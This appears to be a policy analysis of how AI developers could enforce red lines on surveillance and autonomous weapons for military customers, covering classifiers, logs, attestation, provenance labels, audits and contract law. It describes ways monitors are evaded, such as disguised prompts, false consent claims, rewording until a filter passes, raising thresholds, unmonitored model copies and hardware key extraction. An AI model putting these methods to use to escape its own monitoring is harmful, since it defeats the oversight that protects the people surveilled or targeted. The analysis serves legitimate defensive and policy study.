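A disguise can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The near-normal accuracy that AISI found suggests that attackers sometimes avoid this loss, but they can't count on it. A false description should reduce accuracy little or not at all, because the model works on the real records in plain language.

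Anthropic's definition of success also fits surveillance badly. A strategy that got answers to five of the eight questions didn't count as a high-risk vulnerability. That makes sense for weapons, where somebody who gets only part of the method may be unable to build anything. But an agency that wants the home address behind every phone in a city needs only one kind of request to work a million times, even if the classifier would block seven others.

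AISI suggests that a kind of misuse may also be easier to defend against if it has few benign applications, because the developer can block broadly without depriving honest users of much. Few people need instructions for making a nerve agent, but ranking targets and tracing people's movements have more benign uses.

False descriptions also make the classifier harder to train. Wu and Wei point out that a developer has to train a new probe, with new labels, for each new area of harm. Anthropic can produce the labels for disguised weapons questions itself by disguising prohibited requests in known ways. To train on false descriptions, it would have to give identical prompts opposite labels, depending on whether the sentence about consent was true, and the classifier would learn nothing from them.

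Surveillance is sometimes easier to recognise. The operations that Anthropic stopped in 2026 included surveillance systems designed to identify and monitor dissidents. Someone who asks a model to help build an entire system may have to explain what it should do, and the explanation can reveal its purpose. Single analytical requests provide the least evidence, because a model can complete them without being told what the work is for.

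### A customer with time and control of the inputs

Anthropic's testers and the spies of 2025 both had to get past safeguards that someone else had set up. An anonymous attacker has to get an account, keep it, and obtain something useful before the monitor detects a pattern. An authorised customer, such as an army with a contract, starts with much more access.

A government customer has more time to find ways past the classifier than Anthropic's testers had. The testers spent 1,736 hours on the production system. A team of 20 people working 40 hours a week would match that in a little over two weeks, and a government contract can last for years. The customer's staff can also find ways past the classifier without trying to deceive anyone. When it blocks permitted work, they will reword the request until it passes, and over several months they will learn which wording works. Anyone in the organisation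 who later wants to do something prohibited can use the same wording.

The customer also controls what the model receives. It decides which columns of a file to include and what to call the tools, and it writes the standing instructions that accompany every request. If those instructions say that everyone in a database is a foreigner abroad, thousands of analysts will automatically send that claim, and most of them will believe it. The claim may be false because one office mislabelled the data, by mistake or on purpose. The developer could then examine how each analyst behaves and find no sign of dishonesty.

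Sustained, automated work on a large number of targets exposed the espionage campaign because it was suspicious for supposed security testers with ordinary accounts. That clue would be of little use on an intelligence network, where the customer may be paying for exactly that kind of work.

A known customer has more to lose by lying than a stranger does. It has signed a contract, and the developer will know who was responsible if a lie is discovered, whereas a banned attacker can open another account under another name. Everyone who maintains the software can also see a false statement in the standing instructions, and one of them may report it. These are good reasons to expect authorised customers to lie less, but they depend on someone other than the classifier discovering the lie.

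The classifier is probably more useful against an individual employee who breaks the customer's own rules. An analyst who wants to track a former partner's phone can write only their own messages, and can't change the standing instructions or relabel the database. Their requests would also keep returning to one person unconnected to their assigned work, which a monitor could detect by comparing those requests with their colleagues'. The customer would probably want the developer to catch the violation, and could help by confirming what the analyst was assigned to do.

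## Who controls the monitor when the customer is a government?

When a prohibited use results from an order by senior officials rather than from one analyst breaking the customer's rules, the developer has to enforce its red line against the organisation that runs the network, stores the logs and grants the security clearances.

A classifier only produces scores. For those scores to enforce anything, the developer needs control of five things:

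- the rule, which determines how it labels the training examples
- the threshold
- the logs of what the classifier scored and flagged
- the right to block a response or suspend an account
- staff who may read flagged exchanges

The government can dispute the rule because it interprets the laws that the rule refers to, sometimes in classified legal opinions that the developer can't read. The developer also needs new examples to keep the classifier up to date. The most useful ones are exchanges that the classifier got wrong, and on a classified network those are government secrets.

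The threshold is a number in the software's settings, so whoever runs the servers may be able to change it. In the earlier example of the baker's story, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 would let the blocked response through without any change to the rule or the classifier. The developer might notice a sudden drop in flags, but only if it receives the logs. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the logs stay inside unless the customer releases them.

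To block a response, the developer's software has to sit between the model and the user, and the customer must be unable to route requests around it. The developer's reviewers also need security clearances. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favour. A reviewer who finds a violation may be unable to describe it to the executives who could cancel the contract unless they have clearances too.

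### What Anthropic could see and change

The court case produced the best public evidence of how much control a developer keeps. The Pentagon had justified calling Anthropic a supply chain risk partly by warning that the company could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company denied this in April, telling the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its technology.

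The California judge accepted this account in August. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The order describes the monitor as a "limited" safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block a response or affect the model in any other way. Anthropic can't see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare was "purely contractual", and the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

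Anthropic can influence how Claude Gov behaves by training it before delivery. But to change that behaviour later, it has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving it for use. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. It can respond to a new attack on its commercial service by training a new classifier, but it would need the customer's approval to replace the model on the Pentagon's networks.

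These findings rest on evidence from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it had little control. The government had strong reason to rebut that evidence but did not. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

Zvi, relying partly on private sources, had given a different account in early March. He wrote that Claude Gov's safeguards included trained refusals, classifiers that could refuse a request or flag it for later analysis, and company engineers who could monitor queries. The court record is consistent with trained refusals, since it describes Claude Gov as having some of the commercial model's layers of protection, but it contradicts his account of the classifiers. The engineers might have been able to read queries at the customer's site without Anthropic itself having access, but that is a guess. Where the two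 accounts conflict, the court record is better evidence because the other party to the lawsuit could challenge it.

When Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in February, his own company's monitor on classified networks couldn't stop anything. Anthropic depended on its contract and on how it had trained the model, and it couldn't easily find out whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike that hit an Iranian school, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

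### What is known about the other companies

OpenAI says it has far more control, including "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the contract documents released so far don't settle whether it does.

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The section might give OpenAI access to logs, or it might describe how the Pentagon oversees the system.

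The same amendment confirms that OpenAI will place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. According to the readable text, their job is to help government staff set up and use the system. An engineer might well notice a prohibited use while doing this, but that job doesn't include inspecting how staff use the system. The text that might assign inspection duties is among the parts the public can't read.

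The released papers from Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This is weak evidence that those companies lack oversight rights, because The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on their classified deployments.

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an earlier set of deals for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. People briefed on the matter told Albergotti that Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful use" and removed some model-level restrictions. OpenAI accepted the same wording but supplied the ordinary version of ChatGPT, including its standard guardrails. Neither the companies nor the Pentagon immediately responded to his questions.

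| Arrangement | Limits on use | Developer's power to block | Developer's access to logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Contract banned both of Anthropic's red lines (documented) | None through the monitor (documented); trained refusals (reported) | None (documented) |
| OpenAI, classified networks | Three red lines (company's claim); narrower clauses (published by OpenAI) | "Full discretion" over the safety stack (company's claim) | Unknown; oversight section blacked out |
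| OpenAI, GenAI.mil | All lawful uses (reported) | Standard ChatGPT guardrails (reported) | Unknown |
| Google and xAI, GenAI.mil | All lawful uses (reported) | Some model restrictions removed (reported) | Unknown |

By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use", and The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. One of the seven, Reflection, makes open-source models. A customer that runs such a model on its own servers controls the classifier's threshold, the logs and the blocking software, unless a contract restricts this.

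Hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse classified work. Their letter, the Miami Herald reports, warned that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge because the work is classified. Claude Gov shows that this can happen even when a company has written its red lines into the contract.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document from the records lawsuit, an updated Pentagon contract labelled P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government both agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate signed document dated 6 February.

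OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier draft by the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

The government's own account changed several times in September:

1. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract.
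2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
3. A Pentagon official suggested that the document might be a draft, promised a full explanation, and then stopped replying.
4. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

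A Pentagon spokesperson added that the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That statement would be true even if a contract that has since been replaced had included the phrase, but OpenAI denies that too. The final text would settle the matter. The 27 February version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it disclosed this and printed the denials.

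According to OpenAI, the department asked for models that rarely refuse. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". The department may instead have wanted fewer needless refusals, like those FitzGerald and colleagues recorded.

A low refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. Suppose ten requests in 100,000 are prohibited. A model that refuses exactly those ten has a refusal rate of 0.01%, and so does a model that answers those ten and refuses ten harmless ones. A contract that sets a target only for the overall rate gives the developer a reason to loosen its safeguards, because every correct refusal counts against the target.

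The phrase also applied only to the models. OpenAI could have delivered a model that rarely refuses and still run a separate classifier over its exchanges, if the rest of the contract allowed the classifier to block any of them.

### May a classifier block a lawful request?

Under OpenAI's published contract, the department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". This clause could be a permission or a promise. If it is a permission, the department can put the system to any lawful use without breaching the contract, but OpenAI hasn't guaranteed that the system will perform every task. If it is a promise, OpenAI has sold a service for every lawful purpose and would breach the contract by deliberately blocking one with a classifier.

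According to Zvi, both sides in Anthropic's negotiations cared so much about the wording because they believed something close to the second reading. On that view, a developer whose contract allows all lawful use may not build a safety stack that intentionally refuses legal and otherwise safe requests, so any exception has to be in the contract. Zvi warns that this view may be wrong. The department seems to have tolerated the first reading at least once, since OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" in the GenAI.mil deal and still supplied a model that could refuse.

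The rest of OpenAI's sentence also requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are such protocols. The department could reply that the classifiers aren't well established, because their details were still being negotiated after the signing.

The difference between permission and promise matters for only some requests:

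| Request | May the classifier block it? |
|---|---|
| Search Americans' private messages in breach of the Fourth Amendment | Yes, because the use is unlawful |
| Deliberately track one American through purchased data | Yes, because the contract excludes it |
| Select targets for an autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved | Perhaps not, if "all lawful purposes" is a promise and no policy requires human control |
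| Translate a vehicle manual that the classifier mistakes for targeting | Nobody intends this, so the contract should say how many such errors are acceptable |

Somebody also has to decide what is lawful. Zvi reports that Altman said this was not up to OpenAI, but that Altman also said OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the department considered them lawful. Zvi couldn't reconcile the two statements. A developer that trains a classifier to detect unlawful surveillance can't leave the question open, because each training example needs a label.

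A refusal can also have consequences beyond a contract claim. The appeals court in Washington counted Claude's trained restrictions against Anthropic. In the national security case in California, the government stressed evidence that the commercial Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a false positive that a private customer would report as a fault. The California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

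### The federal clause on refusals

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies buy through, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would let the government use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the clause, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would also override any conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts, a law firm, summarised the effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden".

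The draft added that suppliers didn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights. This exemption would probably have left trained refusals less affected than classifiers, because a supplier can switch off a separate classifier immediately but usually has to retrain the model to remove a trained refusal. The model might therefore have kept its trained refusals but lost its classifiers, the safeguard that a developer can update most quickly.

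The draft would also have made it harder to review flagged exchanges. It counted logs as government data and required "eyes off" handling, meaning the supplier's staff could read them only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Checking whether the government had crossed a red line might not qualify as either. The supplier would also have had to record each access and let the government see the records, which would have shown the government which exchanges the supplier found suspicious.

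After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a new version on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it removed both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. The government could use a system only for the purposes in the contract, and was entitled only to the commercially available features needed to fulfil the contract. The limits on human access to government data stayed.

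GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) lists the main changes since June, and a return of the ban on refusals is not among them. The final clause no longer counts metadata and logs as data outputs, which may help a supplier that wants to keep a record of risk scores. Prompts and answers still belong to the government.

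The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that a class deviation works as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time.

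The clause gives the government tools for monitoring by requiring suppliers to provide the means to oversee and intervene in a system, and an audit trail of the steps the system records. It also forbids suppliers to train or improve models on government data without express permission. Because a classifier is a model too, a supplier would need permission to retrain it on exchanges the classifier had misjudged. OpenAI reportedly hoped to improve its monitoring at the Pentagon by learning from real use, and a similar term in its contract would hinder that.

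The clause covers GSA's contracts, but the Pentagon negotiated its own agreements with the AI companies. Hegseth had already ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services must include "any lawful use" language.

### Who should decide?

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. The democratic argument for this position is serious. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and the law holds officers responsible for what they do in war. Albergotti argues that no AI company is likely to take responsibility for military outcomes, so the people who will be held accountable should decide how the military uses the technology. Khlaaf distrusts the Pentagon's request for fewer refusals, but also worries about companies making decisions in warfare that "are ultimately state obligations",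 such as which guardrails constrain a state.

But refusing to supply a product for a particular use is different from commanding an army. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another provider if it didn't want a product with two restrictions. The company also claimed to know how its models fail. A manufacturer that thinks its product is too unreliable for a task has a good reason not to sell it for that task, whoever the buyer is. The California judge noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another supplier.

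These two principles conflict much less before a contract is signed than during an operation. If the restriction is in the contract, the department knows in advance what it can't do with the product and can buy another one. A classifier that blocks responses interrupts the work, possibly by mistake, and the developer may have changed its threshold since the same request last went through.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, an officer with two minutes to decide can't wait for a company to approve an exception, so the department had a fair reason to dislike such an arrangement.

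Yet the department said it feared Anthropic's power to change how a system behaves during an operation, and a developer that can block a response has much of that power. If OpenAI really has full discretion over its safety stack, it has more of this power than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. But OpenAI has less control than its announcement suggests if the department can overrule it.

A developer could avoid most of this conflict by using its classifier only to flag exchanges for review afterwards, and ending the contract if reviewers confirmed a violation. The officer would get an answer, and the government would still decide what to do with it. Later review would suit a long surveillance programme better than an autonomous strike. The developer would also need the logs and security-cleared staff that Anthropic lacked.

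The democratic argument is weaker for domestic surveillance than for weapons. The red line on surveillance protects the voters who are supposed to hold the government to account, and they can't object to a programme they don't know about.

### Whether the customer is watching

If the developer can't monitor how the military uses a model, the military has to do it. A report published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, raises doubts about whether it will. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from NPR, describes the GAO's survey of ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Three officials answered that they "don't know" whether anyone will continuously monitor their projects after deployment. A 2021 Pentagon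 memo encourages such monitoring but doesn't have the force of a department instruction.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, the share of all projects with the same uncertainty could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their officials may not have planned that far ahead. The question covered monitoring in general, which can mean checking that a system still works properly rather than looking for prohibited uses. But a department is unlikely to detect prohibited uses of a system that nobody monitors.

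The Pentagon also has few people to improve matters. Its Responsible AI Division, which helps to teach staff the guidelines, had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026. The GAO thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with recommendations to address the understaffing and to clarify who is responsible for oversight, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

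Willing staff might still lack the information they need. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data about its suppliers' proprietary systems to monitor how they perform. With Claude Gov, the Pentagon had the prompts, while Anthropic knew in detail how the model was trained and where it tends to fail.

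## What can supply the facts that a classifier lacks?

The facts missing from an exchange usually exist somewhere else. An approval console can log which officer authorised a strike, and a broker that sells a file of phone locations sends an invoice. A monitor that uses such records should make fewer errors than one that reads only text, unless all the records come from the people it is supposed to watch. So it matters who vouches for each kind of record.

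### Reading an account's whole history

A monitor that reads many exchanges together can learn how many people a customer is analysing and whether separate questions add up to profiles. Anthropic has published a method for this, called hierarchical summarisation, which it developed to monitor how people use Claude to operate a computer. It works in layers:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each exchange.
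2. A model reads those summaries together and describes what the whole set of exchanges seems to be for.
3. A person reads the descriptions that look suspicious and opens the original exchanges if necessary.

One target was click farms, which make money from huge numbers of fake clicks on adverts. These clicks look normal individually, but not when 10,000 come from one account. Likewise, a request to find where a phone is at night might come from someone returning a lost phone, but that can't explain 50,000 such requests in a month.

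Weak clues can add up quickly. If they are independent, each one multiplies the odds that an account is breaking the rule, just as a classifier's flag does. Suppose one account in 10,000 is profiling a city's residents, and each clue is twice as common in those accounts as in others. One clue raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is still too low to act on. Ten clues raise it to 9%, and twenty raise it to 99%. But twenty requests written from the same template are closer to one clue than to twenty, although the number of people they cover is also evidence.

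Summaries can also lose the evidence. At 100 words per exchange, 10,000 exchanges produce a million words of summaries, so the software must condense them in further layers. Each layer drops details, which may include the one exchange that mentions protesters. A summary can repeat a lie, describing the work as "analysis of consenting study participants" because every prompt contained that phrase. And a customer can spread a project over many accounts, or run a whole department through one account so that the project is hard to pick out from other work.

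The public evidence that this kind of monitoring works against determined users is encouraging but limited. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign because of its sustained activity, but nobody knows how many less active campaigns it missed.

All of this requires logs, which Anthropic doesn't get from Claude Gov. Some commercial customers also negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no logs. They have a good reason, because a developer that stores every prompt to look for surveillance ends up with its own copy of the location records. The developer could keep only summaries, but then a reviewer couldn't check a suspicious summary against the original.

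### Checking who is asking

Under tiered access, a developer offers the same model with different safeguards to different users. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which has strict safeguards and is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for vetted users. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme lets approved customers do cybersecurity work that might otherwise lead OpenAI to restrict their access.

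The developer can supply one missing fact, who the user is, by checking documents, an employer or a professional record. This helps most with requests such as penetration testing, which are usually harmless from one group of users and usually harmful from another.

Vetting is less useful for enforcing a red line, because a red line has no exceptions, even for vetted users. A developer can only use vetting to reduce false positives on permitted work that resembles prohibited work. For example, it might let a verified targeting team rank vehicles without constant blocks, but the developer can't tell from the team's identity whether an officer will read the ranking.

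Even checking identity can be hard at short notice. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. It most likely did so because it couldn't reliably tell which of its own customers were American. It would have less information about the people in a customer's file, who have never opened an account.

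A developer could ask a government customer to use separate credentials for tasks such as disaster relief, counter-intelligence and targeting. The monitor could then flag a relief planner who asks for individual home addresses. But the customer would decide who gets each credential, so an official who wanted the addresses could issue the planner a different one. A thief also gets the trust attached to a stolen credential, as the criminals who stole a business's AI keys did.

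### Labels that travel with the data

A provenance label records where data came from and on what terms people may use it. Information-flow control is software that passes these labels along whenever someone copies or combines the data, and blocks any step that would break their terms. If someone combines a secret document with a public one, for example, the result must be labeled secret too. Computer scientists worked out the basic theory in the 1970s, largely to protect military secrets.

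In symbols, let L(x) be the set of labels on a piece of data x. Anything computed from x and y gets the labels of both:

L(output) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

The symbol ∪ means "everything in either set". Each step, such as looking up a home address, has a set F of labels that its input must not carry. The software allows the step only if L(input) and F have no label in common.

The file of phone locations from the shopping app can serve as an example:

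1. A military command buys the file from a broker, and the data office labels it {bought, US locations}. The local property register has the label {public record}.
2. An analyst asks a model to match phones to houses. The combined table gets the label {bought, US locations, public record}.
3. The command's rules say that the step "list individual home addresses" may not receive anything labelled "bought". The table has that label, so the software refuses.
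4. A relief planner asks how many phones are in each district. That step has no forbidden labels, so the planner gets the counts.

The retailer's copy would be labeled {own customers}, and the copy recovered from a foreign intelligence service would be labeled {recovered}. These labels distinguish three requests that look identical to a classifier.

Flow control can also stop something a classifier would miss. If an analyst asks a model for general-purpose code to find where phones are at night, the exchange contains no personal data, but the code has to run on the labelled file. If the flow-control software is part of the database, it can block the result without anyone reading the exchange.

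In practice, labels tend to accumulate. If a model reads one bought file, everything it writes later in that session could also be labelled "bought", and users will soon demand exceptions. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind (2025), reduces this problem for AI agents by tracking each piece of data separately and checking its labels before the agent uses a tool. But CaMeL is designed to protect an agent's owner from outsiders, such as someone who hides commands in an email. With a red line, the person breaking the rule may be the owner, who also writes the labels.

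Somebody therefore has to label the data truthfully at the start. A broker could digitally sign the label to reveal any later change, but the signature would be just as valid on a label that was false from the beginning. The customer can also copy the rows into an ordinary spreadsheet, without the labels. Blocking all unlabelled data would keep that copy from being used inside the controlled system, but it would also block years of old files that nobody ever labelled. The customer could still use the copy on a second computer without flow control.

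### Limiting what the model can reach

For weapons, the missing facts are where the output goes and whether a person selected the target. A developer can make the first easier to establish by limiting which systems the model can connect to. If its server can send data only to a screen in a planning room, the model can't fire anything directly. Engineers can test this restriction by trying to send a message from the server to the weapons network.

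A limit on connections is stronger than a cloud-only rule, which doesn't restrict where the model's answers go, but it doesn't stop people from passing those answers on. An officer can read the top entry aloud to a colleague, who types it into the launch system without thinking. The false report about the Chinese ship also spread from person to person.

The launch software can require a signed approval to establish who selected the target. US military personnel already carry smart cards that hold cryptographic keys. An officer could use the card to sign a record containing the target, the time, the decision and a fingerprint of the model's recommendation. The launch software would reject any order without a valid signature. A made-up approval number in a prompt would no longer work, because the software would check the signature.

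The records also need protection against later editing. One common method links each record to the one before:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Because each fingerprint depends on the previous one, deleting or changing record 57 would change every fingerprint from there on, and an auditor who had kept a later fingerprint would notice the difference.

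Linking the records can't reveal a strike that was never recorded. To detect one, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the ammunition store. If 40 missiles left the store and the log contains 37 approvals and no returned missiles, three missiles are unaccounted for. The store's staff have no particular reason to help hide an unapproved strike, so their count is more valuable than another log from the targeting team.

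A valid signature proves that somebody used the officer's card and PIN, but not that the officer looked at the target. A busy team might leave one card in the reader all night. The log would at least contain the pattern of approvals, which a single exchange lacks.

### Proving which software is running

A developer may also want to know whether its own safeguards are still in place. On a server that the customer controls, someone could raise the classifier's threshold and never mention it. Attestation is a way to detect this without reading any prompts:

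1. The developer computes the fingerprint of the approved software, including the classifier and its threshold.
2. When the server starts, a security chip computes the fingerprint of the software that actually loads.
3. The developer sends the server a new random number. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprint, using a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

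The random number prevents the customer from replaying an old answer. If someone has changed the threshold from 1 to 2, the fingerprints won't match. The reply contains no prompts, names or targets, so a customer with a classified network could release it more easily than the network's logs. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key, which is useful because the manufacturer isn't a party to the contract.

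Attestation covers only the machine that answers. The customer could run a second copy of the model on another server without a classifier. To prevent this, the developer can deliver the model encrypted and release the decryption key only to machines that pass the check. The model then runs only with the approved software, as long as nobody extracts the key.

That is a real risk when the customer owns the building. In the WireTap attack, published in 2025, academic researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server processor by attaching inexpensive equipment to its memory. An intelligence agency could presumably do the same. Even a perfect attestation proves only that the approved classifier was running, not that it can tell a bought file from a recovered one.

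### People who can ask questions

An investigator can best learn about purpose and intent by asking an officer why an order was given. OpenAI's cleared engineers could discover other facts, for example by tracing a tool with the harmless name "update record" and finding that it sends commands to a launcher, but their employer earns money from the contract.

An outside auditor has less reason to ignore violations, and needs to examine only a sample. Just Security cites a sworn statement from June 2026 by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer about the Iran war. It said a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to work in the Maven system to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", or about one target every three minutes. If 20 of those 2,000 strikes had lacked a genuine approval, an auditor who investigated 280 at random would have had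 about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor could spend a day on each strike if necessary, interviewing the approving officer and comparing the approval with other evidence.

An outside process can also reveal a fact that no exchange contains. The statement about Grok, which linked xAI's model to strikes, became public through a lawsuit against the company. But it came months after the war began, far too late to stop a strike.

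Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed annual independent audits in an October letter to California's governor. An audit of a developer's safety practices might check that its classifiers work as described. The auditor would also need access to a military customer's records to find out whether that customer has crossed a red line.

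The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog with broad rights to the department's records, already has much of that access. But the Secretary can stop an investigation that needs operational plans or intelligence if he decides national security requires it, and the inspector general must then inform Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025. An inspector general is therefore more independent than the team under investigation but not fully independent of the department's leaders.

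The threat of ending the contract gives the department a reason to comply, but it doesn't supply any of the facts that a classifier lacks. OpenAI must first find out about a violation. OpenAI also has a reason to accept an innocent explanation, because ending the contract would lose it a customer.

### What Congress may require

Congress could require the department to create some of these records, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for the 2027 fiscal year, the annual law that sets defence policy. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate failed on 14 July to get enough votes to take up its committee's version.

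The AI provisions are still proposals, and negotiators may drop or rewrite them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the negotiations on 1 December, when the final text was still changing. That week, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* placed the bill in the "final stretch" and reported that leaders were considering merging it with a government funding bill.

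The Senate committee's version would supply the most information about weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to keep records of "target selection data and logic", give human controllers enough information to monitor them, and include a way to stop them. The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and include rules on auditing and traceability. According to Just Security, the update would also cover AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That would clearly include a model that ranks targets for an officer, which the present directive may not cover.

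Another provision, Section 1634 in the bill text published by Bill Sponsor, would make some AI companies report to the Pentagon. It would apply to companies that have defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. They would have to report misuse risks and worrying model behaviour, such as evading safeguards. They would also have to report unauthorised changes to safety filters and monitoring systems if the changes could materially affect a contract or national security.

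| Proposed provision | Fact it could supply | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate: records of target selection | What data and reasoning led to a target | The Pentagon |
| Senate: repository of incidents | When a system failed or nearly did | The Pentagon |
| House: auditing and traceability rules | How an AI recommendation influenced a decision | The Pentagon |
| Section 1634: company reports | Whether someone tampered with a safeguard | The Pentagon; Congress too, if the risk is acute |

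None of these provisions, as described, would give the developer the customer's records. Section 1634 would instead require a company that discovered an acute national security risk to notify the Secretary of Defense within 72 hours. The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Notifying Congress matters if the department is responsible for the problem, because Congress is outside its chain of command. But a company might doubt whether a breach of its own red line counts as a "national security risk", especially if the department thinks the use is lawful.

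The Senate's legal standard also differs from the companies' red lines. According to Just Security, it requires that commanders or operators be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a system's use of force, understand the operational context and ensure compliance with the law. An officer who watches a weapon choose its own targets and is ready to stop it might meet that standard. But if OpenAI's model chose the targets, the use would still cross OpenAI's line against directing autonomous weapons. The records might then show that the department obeyed the law without containing any approval relevant to the developer's rule.

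The Senate version bans some domestic surveillance, AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and lethal autonomous force without appropriate human judgement. It contains no waiver for these bans. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes an earlier bill with the same three prohibitions. According to Just Security, that bill would have let the Secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances.

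The wording of a surveillance ban affects how many hidden facts a classifier would need. DeSilver, in *Senate seeks to expand, restrict AI use with Department of Defense*, quotes a proposed ban on "warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people "reasonably believed to be located in the United States". This would require fewer hidden facts than OpenAI's contract clause, because it depends on people's location rather than their citizenship and, as quoted, has no exception for bought data. The deciding record would be a warrant, which comes from a court rather than the agency doing the monitoring. A lawyer could still dispute whether a single search counts as "monitoring".

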